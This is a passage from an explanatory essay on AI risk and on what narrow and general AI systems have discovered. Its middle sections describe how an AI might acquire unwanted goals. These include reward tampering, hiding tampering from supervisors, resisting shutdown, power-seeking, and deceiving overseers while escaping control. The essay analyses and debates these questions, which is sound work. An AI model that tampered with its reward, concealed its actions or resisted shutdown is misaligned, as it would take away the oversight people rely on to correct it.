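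The disagreement was narrower than the car comparison suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody might build a superhuman theorem prover that was not agentic, and Ngo accepted that sufficiently general and agentic systems would be able to take power even if that was not their strongest skill. They disagreed about how much useful science systems between those two extremes could do, and neither had a measurement that would settle it. Yudkowsky warned that people who do not understand how intelligence works will imagine that its parts are more separate than they are. Ngo thought that the same ignorance could make people lump different abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see could also hear.

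### Dangerous plans without a dangerous agent

An AI that never acts might still produce a plan that is dangerous to follow. Ngo suggested a system that only wrote plans for people to read, and Yudkowsky asked what would make it safe. If a superhuman AI designs a DNA sequence that the reader does not understand, it makes little difference whether the AI or a person sends it to a laboratory.

Ngo then proposed a planner that dealt only with hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer. But someone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical and then carry out its answer. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the strength of the search for a plan, so it would remain whether or not the planner cared about the outcome.

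*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives a version of this argument in which nobody chooses a plan. It describes a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources harm people, because a plan that respects everything people care about has to meet many more conditions than one that only has to work. An oracle that searched the list for effective plans would therefore tend to find harmful ones.

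Karnofsky proposed reading the plans and rejecting the bad ones. The dialogue raises two problems with this. The reader may not recognize a bad plan, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. Suppose one in a million effective plans is acceptable, and the reader rejects 99.9% of the others. Out of a million effective plans, the reader would approve about 1,000 bad ones along with the single good one.

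These numbers rest on the assumption that the oracle picks effective plans without regard to whether they are acceptable. A language model learned from human writing, so when somebody asks it how to cure a disease, it usually suggests the sort of thing researchers do rather than searching every possible plan evenly. The argument becomes more relevant as training rewards plans for working and pushes them away from what a person would have written.

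Ngo's earlier comparison with chess also counts against this argument, since the same reasoning would make chess programs dangerous. He accepted the conclusion for an AI asked to take over the galaxy, but the argument does not establish where between these two cases AI becomes dangerous. He also found it suspicious that this point was supposed to lie beyond what most people can do but within what Einstein could. One participant answered that an AI able to outwit business competitors would be close to realizing that it could outwit people in general. That is plausible, but it is another intuition about where the danger begins.

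It also matters who carries out the plan. A person following 1,000 steps on the AI's advice can stop at step 40 if something looks wrong, whereas an agent might continue. Yudkowsky's examples show that a person may fail to notice the harm, especially when the whole plan is a single DNA sequence, but they do not show that having a person carry out the plan never helps.

### How a system could acquire an unwanted goal

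Neither Soares's argument nor the objections to it explain why an AI would have a harmful goal. Bengio and colleagues attribute such goals mainly to training that maximizes reward, and they describe several ways this training could go wrong.

Developers may reward the wrong thing, which is called goal misspecification. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that is told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases and could bring it to zero by eliminating all life. On a smaller scale, the chemist might score compounds by how many lung cells are alive after a week. A compound that makes the cells multiply without limit would score very well but give her patients cancer.

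A measure like this can work well until a system searches hard for high scores. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Suppose one compound in 100 is a real drug, and one in 100,000 fools the test and scores higher than any real drug. A search of 100 compounds has only about a 0.1% chance of including one that fools the test. A search of a million would include about ten, so the highest-scoring compound would almost certainly be a fake.

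The ability to find unexpected solutions is also what people want from a research AI. A commenter on Soares's argument observed that we praise an AI for solving a problem in an unusual way but complain when it finds an unusual way to get its reward. Developers may not be able to prevent unusual ways of getting reward without losing some of the AI's ability to find unusual solutions.

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game only when it collected a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which earned the same reward during training as learning to collect the coin, so its training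 scores could not have revealed the difference.

A system might also take control of the reward itself, which is called reward tampering. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a trainer who teaches a bear cub tricks by giving it fish. When the cub grows into a grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. For an AI, the reward is a number stored in a computer's memory. A system that understood this and could change the number would get more reward by setting it to the maximum forever than by doing any task. People would presumably stop this if they noticed, so the system would have a reason to hide it and to prevent anyone from switching the system off.

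Bengio and colleagues cite a mathematical result that tampering of this kind is the optimal policy under mild assumptions, if the agent is able to do it. But the result applies to an agent that maximizes its future reward, and the coin experiment shows that training on a reward can produce an agent that pursues something else. An AI that had come to value finding drugs would gain nothing from changing a number in memory. An agent would also have to understand a good deal about its own training to expect more reward from tampering if it had never tried it. Researchers have seen weak forms of tampering in scenarios they designed for the purpose, but those scenarios do not measure how often ordinary training leads to it.

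Imitation is another possible source of unwanted goals. A language model learns to continue texts by all kinds of people, including people who lie or want power. Bengio and colleagues worry that a prompt could lead the model to continue as such a person would, with goals that nobody mentioned. Such a goal could do damage even if it lasted only as long as the text that evoked it. Because it may be that temporary, it is closer to the changeable wants Christiano describes than to the kind Soares describes.

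### Why different goals might lead to the same behavior

The concern is that many different goals give a system reasons to do the same few things, such as obtain money or keep itself running. These are called instrumental goals because the system pursues them to achieve something else. If every unwanted goal led to different behavior, most would probably be harmless. For example, an agent that wanted to fill a laboratory with blue test tubes would be a nuisance.

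In a simple example, an agent has to choose between two corridors. The left one leads to a single end state, in which the agent is off. The right one leads to a junction where it can choose among three end states: working on lung disease, working on malaria, or sitting idle. If the four end states are given random values with no ties, each is equally likely to be the best. Being off is therefore best only one time in four, and the other three times the agent does best by going right. This is because more of the end states it might value are on the right, not because it fears being off or has a special desire to survive.

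The same conclusion follows without any probabilities. If a set of values makes "off" the best state, swapping the value of "off" with that of any one of the other three states makes going right best. There are three such swaps, so for each set of values that favors the left corridor, three others favor the right.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general version of this. It uses Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, sometimes with random results, and receives a reward in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. A reward n steps away counts for only γ^n of its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with a higher γ cares more about the future.

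They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the agent's current state, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward it can expect starting from that state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent looks further ahead. The average is over many possible ways of assigning rewards.

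If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same random reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. So "power" here means having options, and an action is power-seeking if it leads to states with more options.

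The theorem is that when the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Much like the swaps in the corridor example, these symmetries require that the options available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with different states in the same arrangement. Turner and colleagues show that many environments where somebody can shut the agent down have this structure. When the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, most reward functions also favor heading toward larger sets of possible final states.

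The theorem answers the objection that people fear power-seeking AI only because they imagine it to be like a human, since the tendency follows from the structure of the environment and requires no human instincts. However, it is a tendency across possible reward functions, and developers do not choose rewards at random. If they reward the agent only for being off, the optimal policy is to switch off. The theorem is a reason for concern only when combined with something like misspecification or misgeneralization, which would mean that developers do not fully control which goal the agent ends up with.

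The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0, only the next state counts, so the agent compares the two corridors themselves. If their values are random too, it goes left half the time. The number of states each corridor leads to matters as well. If the left corridor led to ten different ways of being off and the right one still led to three states, the best state would be on the left ten times out of thirteen. Having more options in this sense also doesn't have to mean having power over people. For example, an agent in a maze game can keep its options open by avoiding dead ends.

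Actual AI systems may not meet the theorem's conditions. Turner and colleagues assume an optimal policy and a finite set of states, and they leave extending the theorem to trained systems for later work. No developer can train an optimal policy for the real world, and a suboptimal policy may never have learned that money or a backup copy of itself would be useful.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) removes the requirement of optimality and extends the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, which are roughly those that will pursue different outcomes if somebody changes a setting, such as the reward function. Many imperfect ways of making decisions have this property. In the real world, an agent that has gained power can reach more outcomes, so most settings would direct a capable agent toward outcomes that require power. The claim still applies to trained systems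 only insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on, which the agent that ran past the coin did not do.

Christiano found the retargetability of language-model agents reassuring, because people can point them at a different goal. This is compatible with the result, which covers all the goals that somebody could set, while Christiano was considering a person who picks one and can change it later. A chemist who can redirect her agent at any time has good control over it, even if most of the goals she could have chosen were dangerous. She loses that control if the agent's real goal differs from the one in her prompt, or if it pursues her goal in a way that stops her from changing it.

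### What generality, autonomy and capability each add

Generality makes it harder to foresee what a system might do. A chess program can only choose among legal moves. A participant in the discussion of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined asking a general-purpose oracle for help against a grandmaster, and suggested it might recommend asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realize that his opponent knew about an affair and would lose on purpose. Nobody writing safety rules for a chess adviser would think to cover such advice. Bengio and colleagues think narrow systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, are unlikely to have the broad knowledge needed to escape human control. But they warn that several narrow agents with complementary skills might cooperate, so narrowness offers less protection when systems can work together.

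Autonomy removes human review between steps. If each of an agent's 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 63%. If a person reviews every step and catches nine out of ten harmful ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. Review helps much less when each step looks harmless by itself, as when an agent opens an account, rents a computer and copies files for a harmful purpose.

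A more capable system is more likely to succeed at whatever it is doing. This is an advantage when its goal is good, and it also means fewer accidents. But if the goal is bad, a weak agent would probably fail in some obvious way and give people a chance to correct it, while a strong agent might succeed before anybody noticed. Bengio and colleagues expect more capable systems to also be better at exploiting flaws in their goals and at deceiving the people who supervise them.

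Developers can limit the harm from a capable system without knowing its goal by restricting what it can reach and how far ahead it can plan. For example, an agent with an excellent plan to acquire a laboratory cannot carry it out without money or an internet connection. But Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still influence the people who talk to it, and one of them may be willing to carry out the plan.

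## Which discoveries came from narrow tools and which from general systems

If narrow tools could make the discoveries people want from AI, people could get them without accepting the dangers of general autonomy. So far, both narrow and general systems have contributed to discoveries. Until about 2024, the famous ones came from programs that do a single job and never choose their next step. Since then, many have come from general-purpose language models working in loops, and in November 2026 a mathematician announced that one such model had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis.

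### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020 biologists had put about 170,000 shapes into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, but they knew the amino acid sequences of far more proteins.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* how AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. Suppose amino acids 40 and 112 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one of them bigger may spoil the fit unless another mutation makes the other smaller, so the two positions tend to change together across species. A neural network uses such patterns to estimate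 how each pair of amino acids is arranged, then turns the estimates into positions in space. It refines the result by running it back through the network several times. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score, so biologists can see which parts of the shape to trust.

AlphaFold2 also had an unusually good test, a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organizers have given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, then compared the teams' predictions with laboratory results. In 2020 AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how many amino acids lie close to their true positions. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, whose shapes would take a laboratory over 500,000 years to find at a rate of one a day.

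AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, is the best evidence that a tool with no autonomy can solve a hard scientific problem. But few problems have either of the advantages that made this one suit a tool. Biologists had spent decades determining protein structures that AlphaFold2 could learn from, and the CASP contest gave its designers a score to improve.

The designers also did the open-ended research themselves. Their first version won the contest in 2018 but wasn't accurate enough for many purposes, so they replaced most of its design. Soares thought no plan could cover this sort of setback in advance. A narrow tool was enough to predict the shapes, but only after people, who are general reasoners, had worked out how to build it.

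### A drug for a lung disease

The drug company Insilico Medicine ran a real search like the chemist's, looking for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One of its programs used data on gene activity and published research to rank proteins as possible targets. Another designed molecules that might block the chosen protein. Chemists made and tested the promising ones. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a compound worth developing, later named rentosertib.

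*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. The 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The groups were small and the margins of error overlap, so the drug still needs a larger trial.

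These programs did more than the chemist's narrow predictor, since they proposed both the protein and the molecule. But people chose the disease, connected the steps and decided what to do when a compound failed. AI also sped up the shorter part of the process. Insilico had its compound in early 2021, and the trial results appeared in mid-2025.

### Robin

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, built a more general system called Robin out of language models that search papers and analyze data, and used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cells in a dish. Robin then analyzed the results, suggested more drugs, and proposed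 an experiment to find out which genes were involved. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Robin had a good deal of autonomy in reasoning and very little in action, much as people had suggested in reply to Soares. It also needed to be general, because no single-purpose program could read about eye disease, choose a mechanism and then interpret gene data.

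The discovery is modest, though. Tests on cells in a dish are much weaker evidence than a trial in patients, and Robin's developers ran the tests themselves. They also didn't compare Robin with a team of biologists using an ordinary search engine to work on the same disease, so we can't tell how much Robin added.

### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, its language model, had helped discover a new enzyme system. (Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions.) A group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

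Both statements could be true. If the group's findings never influenced Claude's work, then Claude and the group reached the same result separately, which would be impressive. If they did influence it, Claude may only have recognized the value of something people had already found. That would still be useful to a scientist, but it would be poor evidence that an AI can make such a discovery by itself. Outsiders would need to know exactly what information reached the model to tell which happened, and companies rarely publish that.

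### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The clearest cases of discovery by autonomous systems are in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that follows these equations can break down, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the flow can break down.

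OpenAI's researchers chose the problem after hearing rumors of rival work, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. They started on September 1, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and announced the proof a week later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes mathematicians directing 10,000 autonomous agents. If all of the agents had worked the whole week, they would have done about 190 years of work for one agent, too much for anyone to have approved every step.

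It's less clear that the problem required so much autonomy. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on closely related equations. In November they posted a stronger claim about Navier–Stokes itself. Their proof doesn't need an outside force pushing the fluid, which OpenAI's proof relies on and Clay's rules allow. But according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they had not yet released a data file that others need to check it. If the proof holds up, two mathematicians working with AI will have gone further than 10,000 agents did, although they had been working on the subject for longer.

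Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. In an early statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the company said it was unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Hindustan Times, the company later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. As with the enzyme, outsiders cannot check the company's account.

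Outsiders have been able to check the proof itself more thoroughly. OpenAI released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean version does not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Clay said in September that the question had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time reviewing it.

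On October 6 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same model with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts covered hundreds of problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the major findings included advances related to three other Millennium Prize Problems. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

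Humans have checked AI proofs much more slowly than AI has written them. Later that month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described one AI proof as unusual because human experts had worked through it. OpenAI then announced a proof of part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. That proof should count for very little until others can read it.

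### The Riemann hypothesis and nanomachinery

In a written exchange with Yudkowsky in 2021, Ngo predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still far short of general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was less comfortable with an AI designing nanomachinery, molecule-sized machines that protein machines could build. He called the two tasks "different orders of problem" and said it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery offered a way to change the fate of the world.

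The first half of his remark has now been tested. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a simple estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

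According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work in that attempt and had 60 other copies of itself do the checking, while its supervisors did little more than encourage it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis. Even proving that 100% of the zeros were on the line wouldn't be enough, because a few of the infinitely many zeros could be elsewhere without changing the percentage.

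On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they had worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge directing the search and Claude proposing and developing arguments. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse.

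Claude failed when people mostly left it alone and succeeded when an expert directed it, which suggests the direction mattered. But this was not an experiment. Alpöge had studied the August result and may have learned from it, the model may have improved in the meantime, and nobody has reported running the November version without him.

The proof is almost certainly correct. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line per second. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's shared library of mathematics, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and not an easier one, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that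 Anthropic staff then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and that the short version also passed.

Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the argument. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of several AIs, but the second draft still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Alpöge himself said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, and its rules require at least two years between publication and any prize.

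Yudkowsky was therefore right that an AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis without the world ending. But Ngo expected the same thing, so the proof is only weak evidence for one view over the other. It also has no obvious use for anyone seeking power. The Navier–Stokes result has no obvious use of that kind either. The mathematics magazine Plus said the breakdown does not affect how people use the equations for aircraft and weather forecasts.

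Nobody has tested the second half of the remark, because no AI is known to have designed such nanomachinery. That task is probably harder in a different way. An AI can use Lean to check a proof within hours and try again without a physical experiment, but a molecular machine depends on how real molecules behave, some of which nobody has measured. Narrow tools have already done part of the work. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators, designs new proteins by computer. A protein is much simpler than a factory, but his work means that this problem can also be divided into parts, some of which don't need a general agent.

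Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof was much more alarmed than his 2021 remark. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The two views are compatible if the proof is harmless but the ability behind it is not. That depends on whether the ability carries over to other fields. Understanding AI suggests it may not, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding. We can't tell from the proof alone whether the ability carries over, because mathematics is the field where AI gets the fastest and most reliable feedback.

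### Comparing the cases

| Case | How general | How autonomous | Who chose the problem | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | Narrow | Not at all | Biologists posed it; its designers picked the version to solve | Contest organizers, then biologists everywhere |
| Rentosertib | Several narrow programs | Very little | Insilico | Doctors, in a trial with 71 patients |
| Robin | Language models with tools for biology | Reasoned alone; people did the experiments | FutureHouse | FutureHouse, on cells in a dish |
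| Navier–Stokes | General-purpose model | Very; 10,000 agents under broad direction | OpenAI | Lean, and a Cambridge team that found a mismatch with the paper |
| October manuscripts | General-purpose model | Unclear | Mathematicians posed the problems; OpenAI ran the model | Lean for many; human experts for few |
| Riemann, August | General-purpose model | Very; people mostly encouraged it | Anthropic asked for the full proof; Claude made progress on a related question | Two Anthropic mathematicians and Lean |
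| Riemann, November | General-purpose model | Partly; a mathematician directed the search | Alpöge | Lean and several independent checkers |

People set the goal in every case. The August result comes closest to an exception, since Claude was aiming at the full hypothesis and instead reached a different result that was still valuable. That is a small example of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem, although mathematicians had been working on the same bound for decades.

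The more general systems in the table were usually also more autonomous, so it is hard to say which property helped. They are also much newer, and companies have spent far more on them. If they now make more discoveries than narrow tools do, the reason could be generality, autonomy, better training or higher spending.

Another difficulty is that companies announce their successes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection of results. Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each one but didn't say how many other problems it had tried. At $2,000 per problem, each success would have cost $2,400 if OpenAI tried 12 problems, or $100,000 if it tried 500 and the model failed on 98% of them. OpenAI was more open in February, when it released *Our First Proof submissions*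 (2026), for which it ran a model on all ten problems that outside experts had set.

Companies may also leave out some of the human help. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of those ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had at first said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a statement that people also prepared the manuscripts, using the same model. Combining recent human ideas is easier for an AI than starting from nothing, though none of this makes the results wrong.

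To find out whether a discovery needed autonomy, somebody would have to attempt it again without autonomy, and almost nobody does. The closest thing to such a test happened by accident. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written over almost 12 years without any AI. It is incomplete, but his former doctoral adviser considers it credible and says it takes a completely different approach. If the proof succeeds, even the most famous problem in mathematics didn't need AI, and AI's contribution was speed. A failure would still leave open whether a less autonomous AI would have been enough.

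### Curing cancer

Cancer is the example people give most often when they argue that the world needs more powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and that cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95% or more. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of an AI would design and direct experiments and invent new methods, not just analyze data. He thinks a few broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that they often come from a small number of very talented people, so he expects more talent to produce more of them.

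Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI, disputes this in her essay *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer* (2026) and in a later interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She says that intelligence is not what holds medicine back, because there are already more scientists than the available laboratory space and funding can support. By some estimates, medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed roughly flat.

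That is a puzzle for Amodei, but the comparison weakens his claim less than it seems to. A measure that doubles every 73 days is probably counting publications and data, which can grow without ideas getting better. Amodei's claim is about what would happen if there were far more of the best researchers, and an increase in average papers doesn't test that.

Javorsky is enthusiastic about narrow tools, such as programs that find breast cancer in scans, predict whether a compound will be toxic, design molecules, or help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumor. These work because people have collected good data on one question. She contrasts this with the hope that a giant model will find a cure by absorbing everything. She argues that physics and mathematics have known rules that an AI can work from but biology does not, and that cancer differs between patients and even within a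 single tumor.

She also objects to the cost. Companies were set to spend more than $540 billion in 2026 on the race to superintelligence, about 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. But cancer research wouldn't necessarily get the money if the companies stopped. Investors might move from data centers to property instead.

Her strongest point is that AI can save only limited time when trials take up most of a drug's development. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new cancer drug takes two years of thinking and laboratory work, then eight years of trials and waiting. Even if an unlimited intelligence cut the first two years to nothing, the drug would still take eight years, so it would arrive only 1.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law also applies here, with trials in patients as the slow part instead of human review. Rentosertib followed a similar pattern, with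 18 months of AI-assisted design and then more than four years until the results of a small trial.

Amodei anticipates the objection and argues that better AI could shorten the trials too. Trials are slow, he says, partly because most drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the benefit. If a drug that helps a little needs 1,600 patients, one that helps twice as much needs only about 400, whom doctors can find much sooner. If this cut the eight years to four, the drug would arrive 2.5 times as fast.

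Some of the waiting would remain. If a treatment is meant to stop a cancer from returning within five years, doctors have to wait five years to find out whether it does. They could use an early sign instead, such as traces of the tumor in the blood, but they would first have to follow patients for years to learn whether that sign predicts the cancer's return.

The calculation also covers only how fast one drug arrives. Around nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If better choices raised the successes from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, without any trial being faster. If each trial also took half as long, the same total testing time would produce four times as many. So Javorsky's point about time applies more to what AI can do for a patient who is ill now than to what it could do over several decades.

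Predicting which compounds are toxic and which patients will respond are narrow tasks that don't require an autonomous system, and Javorsky would be glad to see tools that did them better. Amodei's argument depends on autonomy mainly for the work before the trials, when someone has to figure out what drives a cancer and which experiment would reveal it. Javorsky's point about missing data could also support his argument here. If biology lacks the kind of data that made AlphaFold possible, someone has to decide which data to collect next, and an AI that chose well would make laboratory work more productive. The size of that gain depends on how badly scientists choose their experiments today, and neither Javorsky nor Amodei has a measurement of that.

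## Controlled tests of AI systems doing research

A controlled test could measure how much autonomy adds to research. A laboratory could give the same model the same 100 unsolved problems in three rounds. In the first, a researcher would question the model and decide every step. In the second, the model would work alone, but the researcher would review its plan once a day. In the third, the model would work alone until it finished or ran out of money. Each round would have the same budget, and the graders would not know which round an answer came from.

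The results could still be hard to interpret. Suppose the model solved 50 problems alone and 40 with the researcher in charge, including 20 it solved only alone and 10 it solved only with her in charge. If both arrangements worked equally well, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The budget also has to cover the researcher. At $150 an hour, two hours of her time would leave nothing of a $300 budget for the model, so an equal budget favors autonomy whenever people are expensive. None of the studies below uses this whole design, but several use parts of it.

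### Unsolved problems in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test meant to avoid the selective reporting that makes companies' announcements hard to judge. The mathematician Terence Tao raised this problem in a 2026 lecture. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, runs the test on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

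Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. If all five models were equally good, both solutions would still come from the same model about one time in five.

Astra's two solutions are unlikely to have been luck. Epoch AI ran it on the problems again, often with more money and with changes to the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four. It also solved three more problems at least once. Reaching those five solutions cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Astra failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, so trying again at these budgets rarely helped with a problem it couldn't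 already solve.

One of the three extra solutions shows how much the score depends on the budget. No two selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured, in a problem dating from 1931, that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this during the official run, but the solution cost $405. Epoch AI had metered Astra at about half its actual price, which made the budget larger than intended. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore left this solution out of the score.

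Writing a proof in Lean can also cost more than finding it. An OpenAI model's answer to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model might find the right argument but reach its spending limit before it can write the proof in Lean. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in the manuscripts OpenAI released that month. Astra's 3% is what one model achieved for $300 a problem, well short of what AI could do by then.

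The test shows that a model can solve some important open problems by itself. No model worked with a mathematician, so we can't tell whether working alone helped.

### Changing the scaffold

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested whether a better scaffold improves results. The test uses 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and mathematicians had probably paid little attention to most of them. The basic scaffold gave the model a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget. A second version added a memory, a to-do list and the ability to delegate work to copies of the model. A third let the model search 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski ran three models on 100 of the conjectures, with up to $200 for each, and neither addition improved the results.

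A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points. The model was also equally free of human direction in all three versions, so the comparison measures the effect of equipment, not autonomy.

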